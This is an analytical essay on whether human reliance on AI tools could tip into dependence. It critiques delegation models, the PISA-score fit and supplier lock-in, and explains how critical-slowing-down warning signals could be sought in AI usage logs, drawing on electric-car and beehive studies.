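Skill loss is less likely to produce a tipping point if people rarely reconsider their method, because the population then splits into skilled people and dependent ones. If cognitive skills have a half-life of 48 days, the folds in the main example by Frigerio and colleagues disappear when people keep each method for more than about a year. Someone who chooses a method anew for every report reconsiders far more often than that.

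Programmers choose whether to use AI almost as often as possible, because they accept or reject its suggestions one at a time. Park and colleagues cite figures showing that users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot accepted 30% of its suggestions at first and 34% six months later. Experienced programmers accepted fewer. Krakauer cites experiments in which people who handed over one task were more likely to hand over the next. Both findings fit a choice that people revise often, with some positive feedback.

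These figures don't show how long individuals keep a habit. An average of 34% could come from programmers who each accept about a third of the suggestions, or from some who accept nearly all and others who accept hardly any. Programmers could change their behaviour together in the first case, but have already split into two groups in the second. Only records that follow the same people for months could distinguish these cases. Similarly, the share of firms using AI can hold steady even as many start and others stop.

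In the delegation models, the person who loses the skill also decides how much to use AI, or colleagues notice that unaided work has got worse and switch. The doctors in Poland did not make that decision. Their centres introduced the AI, and the system switched it on or off automatically according to the date. When a hospital decides, the loss of skill affects the decision only if somebody measures unaided performance and tells the managers. Otherwise, the hospital might keep its AI for years because it routinely renews the contract, or drop it because of the cost, and the loss of skill would influence neither decision.

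This weakens the case for applying the models directly to large organisations. A firm's one-time purchase also looks more like a step in Arthur's random walk than like a choice that people revise every week. But firms renew contracts and set budgets, and their employees often decide how much to use what the firm has bought. A realistic model would probably need slow decisions by firms and fast ones by employees.

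### The fit to school test scores

Park and colleagues fitted their equation for skill to the largest data set behind any of these models. It contains 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, taken from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The equation explains 94.6% of the variation in these scores with three parameters that all countries share: a rate of learning, a rate of forgetting, and a factor that converts skill into PISA points.

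This fit can't test for two stable states, because it leaves out the feedback from skill to delegation that would create them. Park and colleagues used each country's rate of internet adoption as the share of work that people delegate, and the fitted equation describes only how skill responds to that share. With a fixed amount of delegation, the equation has just one stable level of skill.

Internet adoption is also a poor proxy for delegation to AI. Nearly all the tests took place before ChatGPT's release, and having internet access is different from letting a machine do one's mathematics. Adoption rose throughout the period, so other influences that grew over the same years could produce a similar fit. The average score for OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so about 60% of the decline came in the interval that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues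 reply that the decline started earlier and was steeper in countries with more internet use. That is a fair argument against blaming the pandemic alone, but they accept that it doesn't establish a cause.

The high R² is less impressive than it looks. The reported figures imply that the 102 scores have a standard deviation of about 52 points, while the OECD average moved by only 28 points in 19 years. Most of the variation must therefore be between countries, and a model given each country's starting score will explain most of it.

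The equation also needs a starting level for each country, which its three shared parameters can't provide. Park and colleagues compare their model with an exponential decline, which explains 96.1% of the variation with 16 parameters, and with a straight line for each country, which explains 98.1% with 30. They prefer their own model because it has the lowest BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters (521, against 547 and 541). But the exponential model's 16 parameters include a level for each country. Counting the 15 starting levels in their own model would raise its BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

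The fitted rates are also hard to interpret. They are plausible only if time is measured in years, which makes the learning rate 0.013 a year. At that rate, a population with no skill would need about 350 years without AI to regain half of it. School students learn the mathematics in the test in about ten years. The fitted rate may describe slow changes in national averages, but it can't be an estimate of how fast people relearn.

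The forgetting rate has a similar problem. Park and colleagues describe the PISA rate of 0.004 a year as at the low end of the range from their other cases, but those cases use different units of time. The slowest rate among them, for pilots, is 0.002 a month, or 0.024 a year, which is six times the PISA rate. The colonoscopy rate is 0.02 a week, about 260 times the PISA rate. In estimating it, they also treat the Polish doctors as having delegated every colonoscopy, although the doctors did 47% of them without AI.

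Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its two stable states or its threshold. Given how widely the rates vary, even the claim that evidence supports them seems too strong.

### Whether there are two stable states

Krakauer includes a table grading the evidence for each part of the model. The evidence that unused skill fades is graded "strong", as is the evidence that people delegate more when a tool is available and their own skill is low. The evidence for two stable states is graded only "moderate; indirect". It comes from reports that pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and then prefer the autopilot even more.

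Those reports are evidence of positive feedback, which is necessary but not sufficient for two stable states. The pilots might still settle at the same moderate level of automation from any starting point.

Krakauer rates the evidence for the population version of the model as strong, based on labour economics research on automation, but this rating is doubtful. The research shows tasks moving from workers to machines and labour's share of income falling as a result. Both can happen without workers losing skill, and neither shows that universal skill and universal outsourcing are both stable.

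Krakauer also compares groups on either side of the supposed threshold. Among regular users of satellite navigation, those who used it more lost more spatial memory over three years, even though they hadn't started with a worse sense of direction. Expert abacus users can still calculate without an abacus. This difference is consistent with early training protecting people. But the groups differ in task and tool as well as training, so the comparison can't show that a threshold exists or where it would be.

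Krakauer proposes a better test, which is to make a tool more available to a group until their skill collapses, then less available until it returns. A gap between those two levels of availability would indicate hysteresis, provided that the researchers waited long enough at each level for skill to adjust. If skill adjusted with a half-life of 48 days in both directions, waiting six months would leave about 7% of the adjustment unfinished.

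Krakauer also proposes teaching two groups the same material with the same tool, introduced early for one group and late for the other. If there are two stable states, the difference between the groups could be permanent. If there is only one, the difference should fade once both groups have had the same access for long enough. Schools could run this experiment more easily than the first, although it would need several years of follow-up.

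The evidence favours a short-memory model of whether people delegate at all. Practice from years ago counts for less than practice from last month, so an urn with complete memory is the wrong model where lost skill drives the feedback. The colonoscopy results are consistent with a short-memory process with or without a fold. Skilled people may keep too much of their ability, or regain it too quickly, for heavy reliance to sustain itself. The evidence for a risk of dependence is stronger for people who use AI before they have learned the skill.

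### Whether customers get stuck with a supplier

Lost skill has little bearing on the choice between AI systems, so that choice needs its own evidence. Most of the available figures are market shares. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry survey of 495 US enterprises, which estimated that three providers received 88% of enterprise spending on language model APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. One provider had 54% of the market for coding.

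Market shares like these could arise whether customers are completely locked in or not locked in at all. Suppose three suppliers each have a third of the market. If every customer is stuck with their current supplier, nearly all will use it again next month. If customers instead send each job to whichever supplier suits it best, two successive jobs from the same customer will go to the same supplier only about a third of the time.

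Records of individual customers would help, but a customer who never switches may simply have the supplier that suits them best, rather than being locked in. A temporary disruption would be more informative. If an outage pushed some customers to a rival for a week and they stayed there afterwards, past use would clearly matter. If they all went back, either their preferences were fixed or a habit built up over years had outweighed one formed in a week. Comparing new customers with old ones could separate those two explanations, because only the old ones would have had time to form a habit.

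Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, argue that network effects and data from users favour an early leader, citing David on QWERTY and Arthur on increasing returns. They also write that rapid technical progress lets newcomers overtake leaders and prevents stable dominance. They conclude that the risk of lock-in is significant, but offer no data on customers who switched or tried to. The comparison with QWERTY is also loose, because typists had to retrain their fingers, whereas a company whose software uses a model through an API may only have to adjust its prompts and test the results. Switching would be harder for companies that have built a supplier's tools into their daily work.

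A supplier's popularity could also affect its rivals through training data, since new models learn partly from text written by existing ones. Liu and Han tested this with eight small open models, which they retrained for five generations on a shared pool of the models' own text. They varied one model's share of the pool, Phi-2's, from an equal share to 90%. None of the larger shares brought the other models' writing closer to Phi-2's than the equal share did. At 90%, the main effect was to slow a change in style that all the models were going through anyway. If commercial models behave the same way, a leading supplier's text won't make its rivals' writing more like its own, so this influence on training data would neither ease nor hinder switching.

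The evidence on which system people choose is therefore thinner than the evidence on whether they delegate, and it doesn't favour either family of models. An urn model with complete memory would apply only if customers' old choices kept their influence as AI systems improved and earlier data went out of date. If that influence fades within a few product generations, a supplier's lead could still last a long time, but a better rival could eventually end it.

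## Looking for slowing down in records of AI use

AI companies log when people use their systems, so researchers could look for critical slowing down in those logs without a new experiment. The method comes from ecology and climate science. The closest precedent for a new technology is a study of interest in second-hand electric cars, which found the expected signals but left their cause unclear.

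### From a usage log to a warning signal

The analyst first has to choose a population and a task. The people should do similar work and see one another's results, because the tipping points in the delegation models come from people comparing themselves with colleagues. The tax advisers at one large firm, who draft letters to clients, would be a good choice, unlike the firm's whole staff, whose departments could approach a fold at different times. Most of the advisers should still write their own letters, because slowing can warn only that the population's current state is nearing its end.

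The quantity to follow is the flow share, such as the fraction of this week's letters that AI drafted. The stock share, which is the fraction of all letters so far, responds more slowly as letters accumulate, just as it does in an urn, and this could cause a false alarm.

Next, the analyst has to remove any trend. A steady climb in AI use produces high autocorrelation on its own, because levels of use are always more similar in neighbouring weeks than in distant ones. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve and keep only the deviations from it. The curve has to be stiff enough not to follow the deviations themselves. If deviations take ten weeks to fade, a seven-week moving average will remove many of them along with the trend.

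Calendar cycles need similar care, since AI use in a school falls every holiday. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a model that jumps back and forth between two states in every cycle until a jump fails to happen. The timing of the jumps within the cycle gave better warning than variance and autocorrelation calculated cycle by cycle. A comparable sign in a school might be that AI use drops a little later in each holiday than in the one before.

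The analyst then calculates variance and autocorrelation in a window that slides along the record. A long window blurs changes, but a short one gives noisy estimates. If the share has a single recovery rate k and the window has length T, the standard error in the estimate of k is roughly a fraction

√(2/(k·T))

of k itself. With a recovery time of ten weeks and a two-year window, that is 44%. Getting it down to 20% would take a window of nearly ten years. Averaging over 25 separate teams would help more, because it would reduce the error to about 9% in the same two years.

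To test for a rising trend, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is 1 if each reading is higher than the one before and −1 if each is lower. Readings from overlapping windows share most of their data, so a high tau can easily arise by chance. The analyst should therefore simulate many records that have no fold and a constant recovery rate, but the same trend, weekly number of letters and outside shocks as the real record. If many of these simulated records produce a tau as high as the real one, the real tau is weak evidence of slowing down.

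It is better to measure recovery directly where possible. For social systems, Global Tipping Points (2023) lists both the return after a known shock and the long-run change in autocorrelation. In the cyanobacteria experiment, recovery rates fell clearly while variance showed no significant trend. Measuring recovery requires a temporary shock, such as a free month. A permanent price cut changes the driver, so the share should not be expected to return to its earlier level.

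### The electric car study

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, used data from Auto Trader, the UK's largest website for selling cars. From daily advert views between the start of 2018 and July 2023, they calculated the share that went to electric cars. Only about 6% of the adverts were for new cars. The researchers called the signals "opportunity" signals because they regarded the shift to electric cars as desirable.

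The share spiked five times: when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars in February 2020, when it brought the ban forward in November 2020, when fuel ran short in September 2021, and when fuel prices jumped in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues counted the days each spike took to fall three quarters of the way back. The June 2022 spike took more than six times as long as the November 2020 one.

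They also removed the trend with a 50-day smoothing curve and calculated both indicators in a two-year window. Day-to-day autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.76, and variance with a tau of 0.89. To test these increases, they shuffled the deviations into random order 10,000 times and recalculated tau. The p-values were 0.016 for autocorrelation and below 0.001 for variance. Other windows and smoothing curves gave similar results.

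Some parts of the market may have tipped during the study. The share of views for electric cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 began to climb sharply in December 2022, after both indicators had risen, but most signals in individual price bands were not statistically significant.

Longer-lasting shocks may explain the longer return times more simply than a weakening market for petrol cars does. A government announcement is over in a day, but fuel can stay expensive for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars for as long as it does. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each return relative to its own spike controls for differences between events, but this adjusts only for the size of a shock, not its duration.

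In the published reviews of the paper by Boulton and colleagues, the referee Lennart Baumgärtner objected that five return times without error bars can't establish a trend, and the authors accepted this. Baumgärtner also noted that a single spike affects every two-year window that includes it, and that shuffling destroys the data's autocorrelation. The authors replied that shorter windows contain fewer spikes, and that they had shuffled the data in order to remove the autocorrelation.

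Baumgärtner's objection to the shuffling still seems right. Shuffled data show which trends could occur in a market with no memory, but the relevant comparison is a market whose memory stays the same. The 1,286 readings of each indicator also come from a record too short to hold three separate two-year windows. A second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from so few episodes.

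Another reason the rise in variance is weak evidence is that growing interest in electric cars could have caused it. Electric cars' share of enquiries on Auto Trader rose from 0.9% in 2019 to 7% in 2023. If their share of views grew as much and its fluctuations grew in proportion, variance would have risen about 60-fold with no change in the speed of recovery.

It is also unclear whether the market passed a fold. Many electric cars came off three-year leases from March 2023, which lowered second-hand prices, and Boulton and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the upturn in views. A sudden price drop is a fast change in the driver, so views could have jumped in response without any fold. But the upturn had begun three months before the extra cars arrived, so the price drop can't be the whole explanation. The electric share of new cars was 16.5% in 2023 and a little over 18% in 2024,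 which looks more like gradual growth than a jump.

The same group later studied sales in Europe and China, in work published in *Nature Communications* (University of Exeter, *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*). They found warning patterns in the market share of conventional cars just before the pandemic, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026). Signals that come before the shift are encouraging, but a full test would also need markets where electric cars didn't take off.

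### How much slowing a usage log could show

Frigerio and colleagues' model of AI adoption gives an idea of how strong the signal would be. They do not report recovery times, so the ones below were calculated separately from the two equations of their simpler model, in which everyone has the average skill. The calculation uses the settings of their main example, with crowding c = 0.25, a skill rate of 0.05 and spontaneous switching m = 0.002.

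Take a small disturbance u in the share of AI users x, and a small disturbance v in average skill. Near the low-use equilibrium they follow

du/dt = −a·u − x(1 − x)·v
dv/dt = −0.05·u − 0.05·v,

where a = m(1 − 2x)²/(x(1 − x)) + 2m + c·x(1 − x). The disturbance fades as a mixture of two exponentials, whose rates k solve

(a − k)(0.05 − k) = 0.05·x(1 − x).

The smaller rate gives the recovery time. It reaches zero when a equals x(1 − x), which happens at the fold.

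If skill fades with the 48-day half-life that Krakauer estimated for cognitive skills, one time unit is about three and a half days. The last column shows how much of the extra AI use from a brief free trial would remain ten weeks after the trial, if the trial was too short to affect anyone's skill.

| Benefit of AI, b | Share using AI | Unstable share | Recovery time in model units | Recovery time in weeks | Extra use left after ten weeks |
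|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.795 | 1% | 27% | 21 | 11 | 2% |
| 0.887 | 2% | 13% | 28 | 14 | 16% |
| 0.913 | 3% | 9% | 47 | 23 | 32% |
| 0.922 | 4% | 7% | 101 | 50 | 45% |

The fold is at b = 0.925. As b rises from 0.795 to 0.887, the recovery time grows by only a third. It then more than triples by 0.922, so most of the slowing comes in the last few hundredths before the fold. If b rose by 0.1 a year, it would reach the fold about 20 weeks after passing 0.887 and about six weeks after passing 0.913. An analyst who started a ten-week measurement at 0.913 would not finish before the low-use state disappeared. If b rose by 0.01 a year, the analyst would have nearly four years of warning from 0.887.

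Far from the fold, the recovery time mainly describes skill, which takes about ten weeks to adjust regardless of the benefit of AI. AI use recovers much faster. At b = 0.795, about 98% of the extra use from a free trial fades with a recovery time of two and a half weeks. At b = 0.922, nearly half of it fades with the recovery time of 50 weeks. A usage log would therefore show a larger relative change than repeated tests of unaided skill.

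This advantage of usage logs depends on the model, and in other systems the obvious variable can be the wrong one to watch. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. This happens because a system with several variables slows down in only one direction, meaning one combination of those variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) likewise finds that stable behaviour in other directions can hide the slowing, and concludes that a lack of signals is not evidence of safety.

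### Jumps that come without a warning

These signals do not always precede a tipping point, contrary to newmobility.news' description of them. Chance can cause the jump first, as it seems to have done in Park and colleagues' simulations. In an office of 200 people with b at 0.913, six people would use AI and the unstable share would be about 18 people. If a dozen more colleagues took up AI in the same month and kept using it while their skills faded, the office could tip long before its recovery rate reached zero. If similar offices with the same AI at the same price did not jump, that would suggest chance was the cause.

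The warning can also come too late if the benefit of AI rises quickly. Lambiotte simulated a steady rise in the benefit from 0.1 to 1.2, followed by an equally steady fall. With 2% exploration, the low-use state ends at a fold at 0.82. Half the population was using AI by the time the benefit reached 0.86 when it rose slowly, but not until 1.11 when it rose about 30 times as fast. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, the slow rise takes about 70 years and the fast one about two.

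Given how quickly AI systems improve, the two-year rise seems more realistic. A two-year window would cover nearly all of it, so the indicators would barely have time to show a trend. For 29 weeks after the fold, fewer than half the people would be using AI, even though the low-use state would no longer exist. There would still be a chance to act during those weeks, because passing the fold doesn't lock a population in straight away, as Lambiotte's simulations of a temporary boost showed.

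With 0.5% exploration, the population changed only after the fast rise had ended. An analyst can recognise this kind of delay because AI use keeps climbing after prices and quality stop changing. Ecological simulations in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* also showed that the speed of the driver affects whether the signals can be detected.

A jump can also start when somebody introduces AI to a population that had no users, as in Lambiotte's model without exploration. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015) studied jumps of this type, in which a rare event sets off growth far from any fold, in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*. These jumps can't be predicted before they start, but they can be detected early because the growth is exponential at first. Kuehn and colleagues tested this on measles records from 60 British cities between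 1944 and 1966, and predicted outbreaks in the following two and a half months better than chance.

The same check would work on AI use that spreads by copying. If a firm of 4,000 starts with two users and the number grows by the same percentage every week, it has to double about ten times before half the firm uses AI. With a doubling time of four weeks, managers who noticed the pattern after the third doubling would have over six months left before that point.

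### Warnings with no jump to follow

Slowing can also come before a gradual change, as it does in the delegation models with strong crowding. Observers can tell the two kinds of change apart only afterwards, by whether AI use jumped or rose in step with its benefit.

Slowing doesn't show which way the population will move, either. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for the signals in individual students' scores from digital maths practice. Some students showed signals but didn't drop out soon afterwards. Nearly 78% of the students with early signals later had a major change in their scores, so the signals may have been warnings of something other than dropping out. Judging that figure would require knowing how often scores change as much without a signal.

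A change in how much data the log contains can also produce a false signal of slowing down. Suppose the true share of AI-drafted letters stays near 3%, with fluctuations of half a percentage point and a recovery time of 14 weeks. The true correlation from week to week is then 0.93. If the log covers 500 letters a week, random variation in which letters it includes lowers the measured correlation to 0.28. If the firm extends the log to 5,000 letters a week, the measured correlation rises to 0.76, even though the recovery time hasn't changed. An analyst could discover the mistake by checking how long the effect of a known shock takes to fade, since that would be the same as before.

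*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. Testing a method on simulated records can reveal such false positives if the simulations include the features of the real log that might cause them.

Studying only cases that ended in collapse creates a further bias. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated this with simulated animal populations. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was approaching a fold, but 266 out of 1,000 collapsed by chance. Many of those 266 showed rising variance and autocorrelation in their records up to just before the collapse. A population that crosses the threshold by chance has usually had a run of random declines, which looks like slow recovery.

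The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. An analyst would repeat it by looking only at firms that have become dependent on AI and finding warning signals in their old records. The analyst also needs records from firms that had the same AI and did not become dependent. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records and found that none drifted towards one, though they warned that this approach isn't immune to the bias.

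Even a fairly accurate signal gives mostly false alarms if jumps are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 teams will tip this year, and a signal catches 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of the others. It will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones for every threshold, to show people the trade-off before they rely on a signal.

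### A recent test on beehives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, looked for rising variance and autocorrelation, the signs of slowing down, in simulated honeybee colonies. In the models they used, a colony shrinks gradually to nothing as more foragers die, and its recovery slows beforehand. One year of data never gave a lasting significant signal, however often they sampled it. In a simulation of 10,000 days, the signals became detectable after about 1,600 days.

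They then studied ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
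| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Both indicators often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy hives. The plain average did slightly better. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. Still, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reached a similarly discouraging conclusion about lakes.

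The comparison with the plain average also matters for AI. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the recovery time rises about fivefold between b = 0.795 and b = 0.922, but the share of AI users also quadruples, from 1% to 4%. Measuring recovery is worthwhile only if it predicts jumps better than the share of users does. It might, because many technologies grow from 1% to 4% without a jump, but that would need testing.

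### What to record

A useful monitoring system would follow many similar teams and keep the records of those that never tip. For each person and week, it would record how many tasks the person completed and how many of those they delegated to AI. It would also record the AI's price and version, and every change to the logging.

Usage logs don't measure skill, so people would have to do a small random sample of tasks without AI, and somebody would have to grade the results. If AI use recovers more slowly but the quality of unaided work doesn't fall, skill loss is unlikely to be the cause.

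Deliberate small shocks would be the most valuable addition. The firm could give randomly chosen teams a week of free access to an AI system, at staggered times, and compare them with teams that had no trial. All teams would otherwise face the same price and quality of AI, so the comparison would remove the trend without a smoothing curve. Outages would also provide shocks, but the firm couldn't choose their timing or size.

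Such trials would need a lot of data. If a trial raised AI use by two percentage points, then by the calculation above, about 0.3 points of the increase would remain after ten weeks at b = 0.887, and about 0.6 points at b = 0.913. To tell these apart reliably, an analyst would need around 58,000 letters from the teams that had the trial and as many from the others. If each adviser writes 20 letters a week and the analyst pools four weeks, each group would need over 700 advisers, and more if letters by the same adviser are alike.

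A trial that raised AI use by six points would need only a ninth as many letters. But at b = 0.913 it would lift the share from 3% to 9%, which is the unstable share, so the trial itself might tip the teams. The firm should therefore start with small trials across many teams, and make them smaller if recovery slows.

The firm should also decide in advance how much slowing counts as an alarm and how it will respond. If the benefit of AI is rising by 0.1 a year, the few weeks between a clear signal and the fold are too short to design a response. Some responses, such as asking people to do one task in ten without AI, disrupt work so little that they are worth using even if many alarms are false. Withdrawing a system that people find useful would require much stronger evidence.
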